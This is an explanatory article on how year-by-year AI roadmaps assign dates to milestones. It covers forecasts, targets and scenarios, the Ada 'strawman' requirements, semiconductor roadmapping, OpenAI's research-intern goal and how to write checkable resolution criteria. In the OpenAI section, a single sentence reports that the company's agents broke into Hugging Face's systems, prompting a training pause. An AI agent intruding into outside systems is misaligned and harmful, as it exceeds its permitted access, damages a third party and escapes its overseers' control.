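# Year-by-Year AI Roadmaps: Strawman Forecasts and Evidence-Based Ones

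## What a year-by-year AI roadmap claims

A year-by-year AI roadmap lists possible AI milestones in chronological order, with a year for each and some account of how one leads to the next. A milestone is a capability or event that, by a given date, has either happened or not. Single dated predictions are as old as the field. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki that collects them, begins with Alan Turing's 1950 prediction about the year 2000. It also includes a 1965 prediction by Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

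A roadmap entry claims that something will happen and that it will happen in a certain year. It can be right about the event but wrong about the year. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* found most of it right, though this blog post was not an independent review, because its writer had since joined Kokotajlo's team. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened earlier, in late 2022. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected did not happen.

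### One line, four readings

A year-by-year roadmap might include the line "2028: AI systems run research projects unaided." Even setting aside for now what counts as a research project or as unaided, the line can mean four different things, depending on what its writer was doing.

A roadmap entry may be a **prediction** that AI systems will do something by a given year, such as 2028. The writer should support it with either measurements that point that way or the judgement of people whose earlier forecasts have held up. The writer should also indicate how likely it is, since "will probably" and "might well" are different predictions.

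It may be a **target**, a date by which somebody intends to get there. OpenAI, for example, has announced dated goals for automating research. A plan backed by money and staff supports a target. A company can sincerely aim for 2028 while thinking 2030 is more likely, and this is honest as long as nobody presents the aim as an expectation. People often confuse the two, in AI and elsewhere. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, says that businesses frequently confuse forecasts with goals. It defines a forecast as a view of the future that is as accurate as the available information allows, and a goal as what you would like to happen. It adds that people too often set goals with no plan for reaching them.

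A roadmap entry may be part of a **scenario**, a detailed course of events that the writer chose because it is plausible or instructive, not necessarily because it is the most likely. *AI 2027*, which the Astral Codex Ten post introduces, is a scenario. Each step in a scenario has to follow plausibly from the one before, and all the steps have to be consistent with each other. A good scenario can still be improbable, because each added step could fail to happen. If a scenario has five steps, and each is 80% likely once the steps before it have happened, the full sequence is about 33% likely.

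The year may also be a **placeholder**. The writer needed a year at that point in the list and chose 2028, which seemed plausible, to give people something to argue with. A placeholder only has to be plausible, but readers need to know that it is one.

The readings differ most clearly in which objections count against them. A lack of funding is a serious problem for a target, but a scenario can include the funding as an assumption. A measured trend pointing to 2035 is evidence against a prediction of a different date, but it doesn't change what a company intends to do. A scenario fails if one of its steps could not follow from the one before. A placeholder is meant to draw out better dates, so the right response is to offer one.

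### Strawman, in the engineering sense

Engineers and managers use the word "strawman" for a draft that someone puts forward to be criticised and replaced. A well-documented example comes from the 1970s, when the US Department of Defense set out to create the programming language that became Ada.

The department's computing costs were climbing and its suppliers were writing software in too many languages. In January 1975 its director of research and engineering called for a joint programme to make military software more uniform, citing the benefits of a single common language. A working group then issued requirements for such a language in a series of drafts, named in rising order of toughness: Strawman in April 1975, Woodenman in August 1975, Tinman in January 1976, Ironman in January 1977 (revised that July) and Steelman in June 1978. These dates appear in both David A. Wheeler's *Steelman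 On-Line*, which reproduces the final document and traces its history, and Shumate (1981), a magazine article by an engineer who had worked with Ada. Tinman is also dated June 1976, for instance in a Usenet post by Wheeler (1998). A paper by David Fisher, the working group's technical adviser, setting out the Tinman requirements and the reasoning behind them, is from the same month.

Before Strawman, the group had sent a draft round the department and got almost no responses, according to Arthur Evans Jr (1998). Evans had just joined Bolt Beranek and Newman when Strawman came out, and his boss told him to draft a reply. He wrote that the requirements contradicted one another and were wildly overambitious for the time. He says he later learned that the flaws were deliberate, because experts who would have ignored a sensible draft were delighted to explain what was wrong with a bad one. More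 than twenty years later, Evans was recalling something he had heard second-hand, and he only thinks that the idea was Fisher's. There is better evidence that Strawman drew many replies. Fisher wrote in 1976, in an account reproduced in *Steelman On-Line*, that outside contractors responded "overwhelmingly".

The military departments collected the replies to Strawman, and Fisher's institute reconciled them into a consistent set of requirements and explained the trade-offs. They then repeated the process, and by the third version few major changes were needed. Tinman was settled enough for evaluators to compare existing languages against it in 1976, and Shumate reports that they found none suitable without changes. Steelman, the Department of Defense's *Requirements for High Order Computer Programming Languages* (1978), dropped five requirements as unnecessary or not adequately justified,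 according to its preface. It also added several that the contractors' preliminary designs had shown to be necessary. Strawman was written without any such design work and did not need it.

Strawman even contained a time estimate of sorts. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra reviewed its "second cut" in *On a language proposal for the Department of Defence* and was "flabbergasted" by a recommendation that the design of a simple, uniform language "should be do-able in six months". He knew only a few people he would call qualified language designers, and none of them would have thought six months was enough. He had no data, only knowledge of the work, but he was right that it would take longer. AdaCore, a company that sells Ada tools, dates the design competition in its *timeline of ada* from August 1977 to March 1979, so the competition alone took about three times as long as the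 six months. Shumate dates the department's acceptance of the winning design to 25 August 1980, after three years of design, evaluation and refinement. Comparing the six months with those three years is slightly unfair to Strawman, since they included a contest between four teams and the department's own reviews. The figure did no recorded harm in a draft meant for experts to attack, but in a budget it would have looked like an estimate.

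Despite the similar name, the straw man fallacy is different from an engineering strawman. Walton, in *The straw man fallacy*, analyses it as misrepresenting someone's commitments in order to refute that person's argument. For example, Ben wants modest limits on factory pollution, but Anna claims that he wants to abolish industry and argues against that instead. An engineering strawman misrepresents nobody, because the person who builds it admits that it is flimsy and asks others to criticise it.

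The two meanings of "strawman" can apply to the same forecast. If a roadmap's author marks 2028 as a placeholder and a critic refutes it as the author's considered forecast, the critic has committed the straw man fallacy. Walton's test is what people have actually committed themselves to, with their exact words as the best evidence. An author who prints "2028" without marking it as a placeholder can therefore hardly complain when readers take it for a prediction.

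"Strawman forecast" has no settled definition in writing about AI. Here it means a provisional forecast offered for others to criticise and replace, whose dates need only be plausible. An evidence-based forecast is one whose dates follow from stated data, methods and assumptions that other people can check. These labels describe how a date is supported and do not settle whether it will prove right, since a strawman date can, by luck, be more accurate than a carefully calculated one.

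### What "2028" leaves out

Even when someone plainly means "2028" as a prediction, the year is usually shorthand for a probability distribution, which gives each possible year a share of the total probability and leaves some for "never". Hardly anyone who predicts 2028 would rule out 2027 or 2031. Here is an invented example for the research-projects line.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
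|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 15% | 21% |
| 2029 | 11% | 32% |
| 2030 | 8% | 40% |
| 2031 | 6% | 46% |
| 2032 | 5% | 51% |
| 2033 to 2040 | 3% a year | 75% |
| Later, or never | 25% | 100% |

The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2028. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2032. The median is four years later because arrival cannot be much earlier than 2027, which is nearly now, but it can be much later. Most of the probability is therefore concentrated in the early years, with a long tail after them. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape.

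Someone who writes "2028" is correctly reporting the most likely single year in this table, but the chance that AI systems will be running research projects by the end of 2028 is only 21%.

An interval conveys the spread. A 50% interval runs from the year in which the running total passes 25% to the year in which it reaches 75%, which in the table means from 2029 to 2040. Oddly enough, the most likely year is not in it. An 80% interval leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end. It would start in 2028, and where it stopped would depend on how much of the last row belongs to "never". If that were more than a tenth, the interval would have no end at all. (For a similar reason nobody can work out an average year of arrival once "never" has any probability, and forecasters tend to give medians instead.)

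The mode and median also differ in real forecasts. *AI 2027* centres on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research until it far exceeds human ability. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median for this moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. The team kept the scenario in 2027 because that was still his mode, "and because it would be annoying to change". Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, which is much more informative than the year in the title.

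Forecasters can also give cumulative probabilities for several dates instead of a single headline year. *Timeline of AI timelines* quotes a 2021 forecast by Holden Karnofsky, of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, for AI that could transform the world by automating science and technology. He gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His median was therefore 2060, but he claimed little about any one year and left about a one-third chance that such AI would arrive after 2100 or never.

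### Three terms of measurement

Some forecasters get their distributions by asking people. Others start from measurements, and three terms come up whenever they do.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare different AI systems, or this year's systems with last year's. Scores are usually percentages. A rise from 60% to 70% on a set of programming problems does not directly measure what the system could do in a laboratory.

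The time horizon is intended as a more informative unit. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the task. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known measurements. A system with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, though the system itself may take four minutes or all night. The same system will have a shorter horizon at 80% because it has to be more reliable, so a time horizon means very little without its success rate.

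If the horizon is one hour today and its doubling time is six months, it will be four hours in a year, 16 hours in two years and 64 hours in three, which is more than one and a half working weeks. To put a date on the research-projects line, someone still has to decide how long a task "running a research project" is and give a reason to think the doubling will continue.

### Why it matters which one it is

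People plan around the dates in a roadmap. A university that reads "2028: AI systems run research projects unaided" may reconsider how many doctoral students to admit, and a government that needs two years to write rules may conclude that it has to start now. If the entry is a prediction, both should ask how probable it is and whether they could cope with being wrong. If it is an organisation's target, they should look at that organisation's plan and its record of hitting targets. If it is a scenario, they can use it to rehearse what they would do. A placeholder gives them no reason to change anything, though they may want to suggest a better number.

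But all four look the same on the page, and a precise year looks calculated. Someone who reads "2028" rather than "some time in the next fifteen years" will naturally assume the writer had a reason for choosing it. Dijkstra could see through "six months" because he knew what designing a language involved. Few readers of an AI roadmap know enough to judge an entry about automated research in the same way, and even specialists disagree.

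Definite years are worth keeping in a roadmap because readers can object to them more specifically than to vague dates. The Astral Codex Ten post is offered in the hope that it will "get people talking specifics about why they disagree". But the same precision makes a placeholder year easy to mistake for a finding. Mind Tools, a publisher of management training, advises anyone circulating a strawman to label it clearly, and perhaps to use one only where they can control who receives it. Someone who posts a roadmap on the open web has no such control, and many people will see the year on a slide or in a headline without the label.

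## How technology roadmaps are built

Engineers drew up dated roadmaps long before anyone made them for AI, and their employers spent money according to the dates. Kerr and Phaal's *Technology roadmapping* traces the practice to NASA, whose staff presented a chart of future missions as a "coarse roadmap" in the early 1960s. The electronics company Motorola developed a widely adopted version in the 1970s, and the American chip industry produced a shared roadmap in 1992. Most of the dates in these roadmaps are targets. Planners start with something they need by a certain year, then use forecasts to check whether they can have it by then.

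### The Sandia process

*Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997) sets out a general roadmapping procedure for Sandia National Laboratories, an American national security laboratory with a shrinking budget. Its running example is a car that uses less fuel.

Before anyone draws a chart, the people who will pay for the work and carry it out have to agree that they have a problem a roadmap could help with, because otherwise they won't use it. They bring in marketing, manufacturing and research staff, customers, suppliers and, for an industry-wide roadmap, government and universities. They also decide what the roadmap will cover and how far ahead it will extend. Industries typically look at least 10 to 15 years ahead, with intermediate points every three to five years, which is much coarser than one entry a year. This preliminary phase alone can easily take an industry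 six months.

Development then takes seven steps.

1. The participants agree on a product and the need for it, here an energy-efficient car. If they are unsure what people will need, they write scenarios (a huge oil discovery, another oil shock) and look for needs that turn up in all of them.
2. They choose the critical requirements, such as fuel economy, reliability, safety and cost, and attach figures and dates: 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005.
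3. They list the areas of technology that could help, including materials, engine controls and sensors.
4. They translate the requirements into "technology drivers", the variables that decide which technology to pick. For materials, one driver is the weight of the car. For engine controls, it could be the speed of the computer that runs the engine. Each driver gets its own dated target, which follows from the 80 miles per gallon.
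5. They identify alternative technologies that could meet those targets and estimate when each will be good enough. If they mean to pursue several at once, they fix decision points for choosing a winner or dropping a loser.
6. They recommend which alternatives to pursue. A faster route may not be worth paying for if the car is waiting on some other part anyway.
7. They write the report, which covers the current state of each technology, the areas they left out and the "show-stoppers", meaning problems that would sink the whole roadmap.

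Only in the fifth step do participants estimate when something is likely to happen. The dates in steps two and four are when somebody needs a result, and the 80 miles per gallon figure is not based on a trend in fuel economy. Suppose the participants need a fast enough engine computer by 2005 but expect one in 2008. They have to find another technology, spend more to speed this one up, or give up on 2005. A roadmap with a single year for each entry hides the three-year gap and the need for that decision.

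A fairly small group does all this, so in the follow-up phase a much larger group critiques the draft. They check whether the recommended technologies would meet the targets and whether the drafters missed any. They then write an implementation plan and review the roadmap regularly, ideally at the pace the technology is changing. Garcia and Bray expect the first edition to be more uncertain about years further ahead. Some of that uncertainty is resolved as people explore the technologies, though new uncertainties may appear.

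### Where the strawman comes in

The chip industry's 1992 roadmap shows what happens to a strawman in practice. American chipmakers feared that Japanese competitors would put them out of business, and their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, decided to plan 15 years ahead. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) reconstructs the process from interviews with four participants.

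A steering committee of about 20 senior people from industry and government divided the field into 11 technical areas, among them packaging and lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon). Before the working groups met, the head of each one sent members a paper of about 25 pages that included a strawman roadmap. Members had to read the paper to take part. In November 1992, nearly 200 people spent three days in a Texas hotel arguing about the drafts, from seven in the morning until at least ten at night. Anyone who brought up something other than the industry's needs had to pay a fine.

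Garcia calls the planners' view of what the industry would need in 15 years "a learned guess", and gives this as one reason for starting with strawmen. Nothing that the planners had drafted before the workshop "survived 100 percent". Chipmakers, suppliers, academics and officials argued over the drafts and replaced them with agreed roadmaps and a list of things that could go wrong. These roadmaps were better supported than the learned guess because some of the participants knew whether a given tool was likely to be ready, but they still rested mostly on expert judgement rather than measurement.

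Some of the figures did come from a trend. The working groups started from an overall table, which Spencer and Seidel reproduce in *International Technology Roadmaps*. (Seidel chaired one of the groups.) Two of the table's rows illustrate the trend.

| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature, in micrometres | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
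| Capacity of a DRAM memory chip | 16 Mb | 64 Mb | 256 Mb | 1 Gb | 4 Gb | 16 Gb |

Spencer and Seidel state Moore's Law as a quadrupling of memory capacity every three years. The law is named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who chaired the workshop. The planners extended the historical pace to 2007, and the working groups then looked for what the industry would have to do to maintain it. Under the ground rules, they could not recommend new organisations or assume significantly more industry investment.

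When the industry revised the roadmap in 1994, many experts doubted that Moore's Law would hold for another 15 years. But the participants could not agree on a slower rate, so the organisers kept the old one. That is a fairly weak basis for the roadmap's dates, and readers who saw only the new table would not have known about it.

In 1987 Charles Willyard and Cheryl McClees published an article about Motorola's roadmapping process, which Kerr and Phaal summarise. Motorola's roadmap for a product line consisted of eight documents, including a description of the business, a forecast of the technology, a chart matching products to technologies over time, and an allocation of engineers and money. The last document was a minority report for senior managers on promising products or processes that had neither general agreement nor a persuasive champion, so that they would not "slip through the cracks".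 *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation* (Phaal, 2020) describes the minority report as a requirement, which Motorola used to challenge its own consensus.

Motorola intended this method to rescue neglected ideas, not to record doubts about dates, but it would also have suited the chip industry in 1994. Doubters could have written down the year in which they expected progress to slow, and why, so that anyone planning a factory could read both views.

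### Layers on a timeline

Robert Phaal and his colleagues at Cambridge University draw a roadmap as a chart with time running from left to right and layers for the market at the top, products in the middle and technologies at the bottom. Phaal says the layers cover why an organisation should act, what it should do and how, while the timeline shows by when. Kerr and Phaal trace the three-layer form to a 1997 article by Pieter Groenveld of Philips. EIRMA, a European association of research managers, soon added layers for outside influences, for skills and scientific knowledge, and for resources such as money.

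In one of the Cambridge workshops, people from different parts of an organisation fill in a large wall chart together. They choose the most important topics, and small groups draft a roadmap for each one using a common template.

The layers are useful because each entry has to connect to entries in other layers. The earlier line, "2028: AI systems run research projects unaided," belongs in the product layer. The layer above should show who wants such a system and would pay for it. The layer below should show what the system depends on, perhaps the ability to keep to a task for weeks, enough computing power for the experiments, and some way for people to check the results. If the drafters don't expect a way to check results until 2031, they can see that 2028 conflicts with that date. A plain list of AI milestones has only the product layer, so nobody can check it this way.

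Two companies made changes that would suit AI roadmaps. In 2000, Gary DeGregorio of Motorola described a chart that showed the near term year by year and the distant future as a single block, which avoids false precision about the later years. Lucent, a telecommunications company, put its assumptions on the timeline, each at the point when planners expected to learn whether it was true.

### Working backward and working forward

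Kerr and Phaal, drawing on EIRMA's 1997 guide, describe two ways to fill in such a chart. Planners can work backward from a fixed goal to find a way to reach it, or forward from a technology to see where it could lead, arriving at goals only at the end. Garcia and Bray's fuel-saving car is an example of working backward. They contrast it with an "emerging technology roadmap", in which a company forecasts how a single technology will develop and trusts that uses for it will emerge.

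Within two years, the chip industry built one roadmap from a goal and another from the historical pace, and the two gave different dates for the same technology. In April 1991, a government-sponsored workshop set the goal of a manufacturing process with 0.12-micrometre features by 2000, ahead of existing forecasts. According to Spencer and Seidel, the participants were to determine whether this was feasible, which efforts were most critical and when funding would be needed. They produced a roadmap for reaching the goal. People in the industry generally thought they could speed up the technology but questioned whether it would be worth the cost. The 1992 roadmap, which followed the historical pace, put 0.12 micrometres in 2004.

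Neither date was a mistake. The 2000 date was conditional on a list of things that had to happen first, while the 2004 date was closer to an expectation, assuming the industry would continue as it had been.

Working backward from a goal can show that it is out of reach. Suppose a company wants AI systems to run research projects by the end of 2028, and it needs two years to build the data centre, a year to train the systems and a year to test them. It has to start building by the end of 2024. If it hasn't, it will miss the date unless it can shorten a step or overlap two of them. If the steps fit, the goal is possible, but any of them could still fail or run late. To show that the systems will probably arrive in 2028, the company also has to work forward from how quickly such systems have been improving or how long similar projects have taken. This projection can also be wrong, because it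 assumes that past trends will last.

### When a forecast helps to cause the event

The semiconductor roadmap was public, and its readers included the companies that could make it come true. A chipmaker cannot move to smaller features without lithography machines and materials that suppliers need years to develop. Once everyone expected 0.25-micrometre features to arrive in 1998, a supplier could start early and count on having customers. SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium, judged proposed projects partly by whether and where they fitted the roadmap, according to Garcia and Bray, and many other organisations based their own development plans on it.

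The industry therefore met the roadmap's dates partly because companies worked to meet them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, quotes Moore calling the curve "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1996. He reasoned that every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up. Roadmaps were partly meant to have this effect. Robert Galvin, Motorola's former chief executive, listed attracting resources from business and government among their purposes.

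The semiconductor roadmap was only partly self-fulfilling, since agreement among chipmakers cannot shrink a transistor beyond what physics allows. But because chipmakers were all working towards the same dates, meeting them showed that the industry could coordinate, which is weak evidence that the same method would correctly date a milestone nobody is organising to reach.

Sarma and colleagues argue that AI forecasts also influence what they predict. Optimistic forecasts may speed up development by bringing in funding and talent and making regulation seem urgent, while pessimistic ones can slow it by reducing investment or making people complacent. They see an advantage in this influence, because shared timelines could help people coordinate safety research and prepare regulation, much as the chip industry coordinated its suppliers.

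They also see two dangers. The first is that forecasters and AI companies may all be wrong in the same direction, because they move in the same social circles and share some incentives. Five forecasts of 2030 from people who read one another's work are weaker evidence than five independent ones. The second is that a forecast may provoke a reaction that changes the outcome in ways nobody intended. For example, a forecast of fast progress could lead to regulation that helps slow progress down.

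All of this is plausible, but Sarma and colleagues do not estimate the size of the effect. It is probably weaker than it was for chips, where firms had a common measure and suppliers who worked to a common schedule. Without an estimate, nobody can adjust a forecast date to account for the effect, but readers can ask whether the forecasters are also in a position to make the forecast come true.

### OpenAI's two dates

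OpenAI is clearly in that position. In October 2025 it gave September 2026 as the date for an AI system at the level of a research intern, and March 2028 for a more capable automated researcher. The press did not consistently treat these dates as targets. The Information reported them as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, about what the company expected. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes them in a single sentence as both deadlines and predictions by chief executive Sam Altman.

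In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, OpenAI calls the intern a goal. "Goal" is the better word for both dates, because OpenAI chose them and directs the staff and computing power that go towards meeting them. The post does not derive either date from a trend or attach a probability to it. OpenAI may well have expected to meet them, but an outsider cannot tell how confident it was.

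The post announces that OpenAI has reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. It also contains a good deal of evidence about how OpenAI's researchers work:

- By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a day. (An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps.) Before June the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time.
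- The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices.
- From January to July agents generally became more successful at the tasks that researchers gave them, at several levels of difficulty.
- People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

This is convincing evidence that OpenAI's researchers hand a lot of work to agents and that the agents are getting better at it. It is less convincing evidence that OpenAI has met its goal. The definition includes tasks that take a few days, but the post's only figure for human intervention covers tasks of up to one working day. Needing help does not disqualify the system, since an intern works under direction. But the definition also gives no success rate, so it does not distinguish a system that completes a three-day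 task one time in ten from one that does so nine times in ten.

The 3.1 figure measures how long the agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a task a person could do in one still adds a full workday to the total. eWeek similarly says that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, and its post cites no outside check. It used an AI agent to classify tasks as successes or failures, and it left out those with an uncertain outcome. If 100 tasks included 60 successes, 20 failures and 20 that the agent could not classify, leaving out the last 20 would give a success rate of 75%. The true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and it would be towards the lower end if unclear results were more often failures. OpenAI is open about much of this. It calls its measurements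 preliminary and notes that researchers ran more experiments in a period when they also had much more computing power.

The second goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is harder to assess. OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" towards this system, which it describes as able to advance deep learning and alignment research under human supervision. It says people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents wrote. Unlike an intern, a researcher would presumably have to do some of this work.

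OpenAI could also miss the date on purpose. The post says the company will slow or stop development if it cannot make a system safe enough. It had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by a further 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed, but work on the most capable model slowed.

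Planners following the Sandia process would by now have set intermediate targets leading up to March 2028, such as how long a task the system should manage by spring 2027, how often it should succeed and how much help it may have. The post includes no such targets, so outsiders will have little to check OpenAI's progress against until March 2028.

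## Defining milestones that can be checked

OpenAI's definition of a research intern did not specify a success rate, so outsiders could not show that the company had missed its goal. A roadmap writer can avoid this problem by giving each milestone a **resolution criterion**, a written rule for deciding whether it has been reached.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI agent that turns rough ideas into forecasting questions. The agent has to define every relevant term, which is much easier for "missile" than for "war". It also has to make sure that the answer will be available from some source on the closing date. One example of a bad question is whether global investment in AI will pass $150 billion according to a report by Gartner, McKinsey "or similar". The terms are fairly clear, but such a report may never exist.

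### Rewriting "AI agents do real research"

Many roadmaps have a line like "AI agents do real research". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and asked about three milestones that could each fit that description. The first is for an AI system to download an existing language model and train it further to do better on a chosen benchmark. The second is to replicate a published machine-learning study. The third is to take a one-sentence research question, carry out a new study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. In all three cases, people give the system no further input.

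The combined forecast gave the first of these at least an even chance by 2028. It gave an even chance of replicating a study within 12 years (about 2035) and of writing a new paper within 19 (about 2042). These forecasts are now three years old, but they show how much the date for "research" depends on which task is meant.

Here is one way to rewrite the line, using the new-paper version of the task. The numbers are invented.

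| Field | Rewritten milestone | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Given a one-sentence question in machine learning, run a study that helps to answer it and write a paper. Outside researchers supply 40 unpublished questions. | Passing off a summary of other people's work as research |
| Comparison group | 40 papers that human teams submitted to a leading conference that year | Comparing the system with beginners, or with nobody |
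| Success rate | Reviewers would accept at least as many AI papers as human ones, and at least 10 | One lucky paper |
| Cost | At most $20,000 of computing per question, including failed attempts | Making a thousand attempts and keeping the best |
| Human help | None after the system receives the question, not even choosing between drafts | A researcher quietly steering the work |
| Judge | Three reviewers per paper, chosen by the conference, who don't know which papers are AI-written | A developer marking its own work |
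| What counts | A demonstration run by outsiders. The system need not be on sale. | A later argument about whether an unreleased system counts |
| Deadline and source | The test ends by 31 December 2028, and the conference publishes the results by 31 March 2029 | Waiting for a report that never appears |

Some of these choices are awkward. The minimum of 10 is needed because reviewers might reject nearly all the human papers, and the AI system could then match them with very few acceptances. If reviewers accepted 11 human papers and 10 AI papers, the milestone would count as missed, although a difference of one paper could easily be chance. Any cutoff will produce close cases like this, so it is better to set it before anyone knows the results.

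The rewritten milestone is also narrower than the original line. The system doesn't choose its own question, so anyone who considers that the most important part of research will say this isn't real research. They may be right, and they can write a harder milestone with its own date. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar narrowing on forecasting platforms, which have to turn "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) into something checkable. They think the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions, because narrower targets are easier to reach.

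Sarma and colleagues want governments to set observable triggers for revising their plans. One of their examples is that "the percentage of AI research substantially automated by AI systems exceeds 50 percent", but they don't specify whether this is a percentage of tasks, working hours or spending. If AI systems took over 60% of the tasks, but those tasks used to fill only 20% of researchers' time, officials could disagree about whether the trigger had been reached.

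### One survey, 2047 and 2116

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would outperform people at everything, and they worded the question in two ways.

- High-level machine intelligence arrives once machines working without human help can do "every task better and more cheaply" than people can.
- Full automation of labour arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation reaches that point once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

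Both wordings came with instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The median was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the median of the averaged curve, rather than the middle answer from a list of years.

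Disagreement about how fast the technology will improve can't fully explain the 69-year gap. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply in 2047, it is hard to see which occupation would take another 69 years to automate. Someone with a consistent view of technical progress should give similar dates for tasks and occupations. The two earlier surveys also found a gap, with medians of 2061 and 2138 in 2016, and 2060 and 2164 in 2022.

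Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some of those asked about occupations may have allowed for a disaster. Before the question about all occupations, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instruction to consider only when it would be feasible.

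The form of a question can change the forecast even when the milestone's definition stays the same. Half the respondents gave the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and their combined median was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability for a given year, and their combined median was 34 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave both equal weight in their 2047 estimate.

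Definitions also change as people pass the results on. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", a reading that survey respondents were told to avoid. In one passage they also pair the survey's result for high-level machine intelligence with another survey's much easier definition, under which AI only has to do most professions as well as a typical person. A roadmap writer who takes 2047 from a summary like this could attach it to the wrong milestone. Copying the survey question along with the year would help avoid this.

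### Existence, use and effects

The mistake about deployment is surprising because Sarma and colleagues otherwise carefully separate three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. People then build it into widely used products or ways of working. Later, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. An AI researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" could therefore both be right.

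Stages can be decades apart. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against assuming the old delays will apply.

Grace and colleagues' survey adds a stage before all of these. It defined a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, if it chose to. A task could therefore be feasible even if nobody had built such a system. This is a sensible way to ask about technical progress, but it makes the forecast hard to grade, because the grader has to judge what a laboratory could have done.

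The date of an automated research milestone could depend heavily on whether it requires a demonstration or a release. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or the government. Those who expected secrecy mostly thought that companies would not want to help their competitors, or would rather spend scarce computing power on their own research. If they are right, a milestone that requires a release could be met years after the capability is in use, or never. A milestone that counts internal systems would have a more meaningful date, but outsiders would have to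 rely on the company or an inspector to learn that it had been met.

Field and colleagues told interview participants to think of AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They adapted this from a stricter definition, in which the systems could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and loosened it to avoid steering people towards one picture of the future. The loose definition is reasonable in an interview, but it would be a poor milestone in a roadmap because someone could argue that coding assistants already met it in 2025.

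### Three ladders

A roadmap needs several milestones in order, which its writer can rank by the length of task a system can manage, the job it can take over, or its benchmark score.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. The time limit applies only to the experts. This definition gives a scale of task lengths, such as from a one-minute AGI to a one-month AGI, so forecasters can give a year for each length instead of arguing about whether a system is "really" AGI.

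The t-AGI standard is harder to meet than the time horizon that METR measures. A system that completes half of a set of day-long software tasks is not a one-day AGI, because it would have to succeed at most day-long tasks, including those in fields such as law or design, where it may do badly. Checking t-AGI properly would mean testing experts in many fields, and each expert would need a month to complete a single one-month test. Length is also only a rough guide to difficulty. Checking ten thousand invoices and working out why a new kind of engine keeps failing might both take a month, but only the invoice work divides into thousands of short tasks. Ngo expects AI to become capable of different one-month tasks closer together in time than people might otherwise think, though not all at once.

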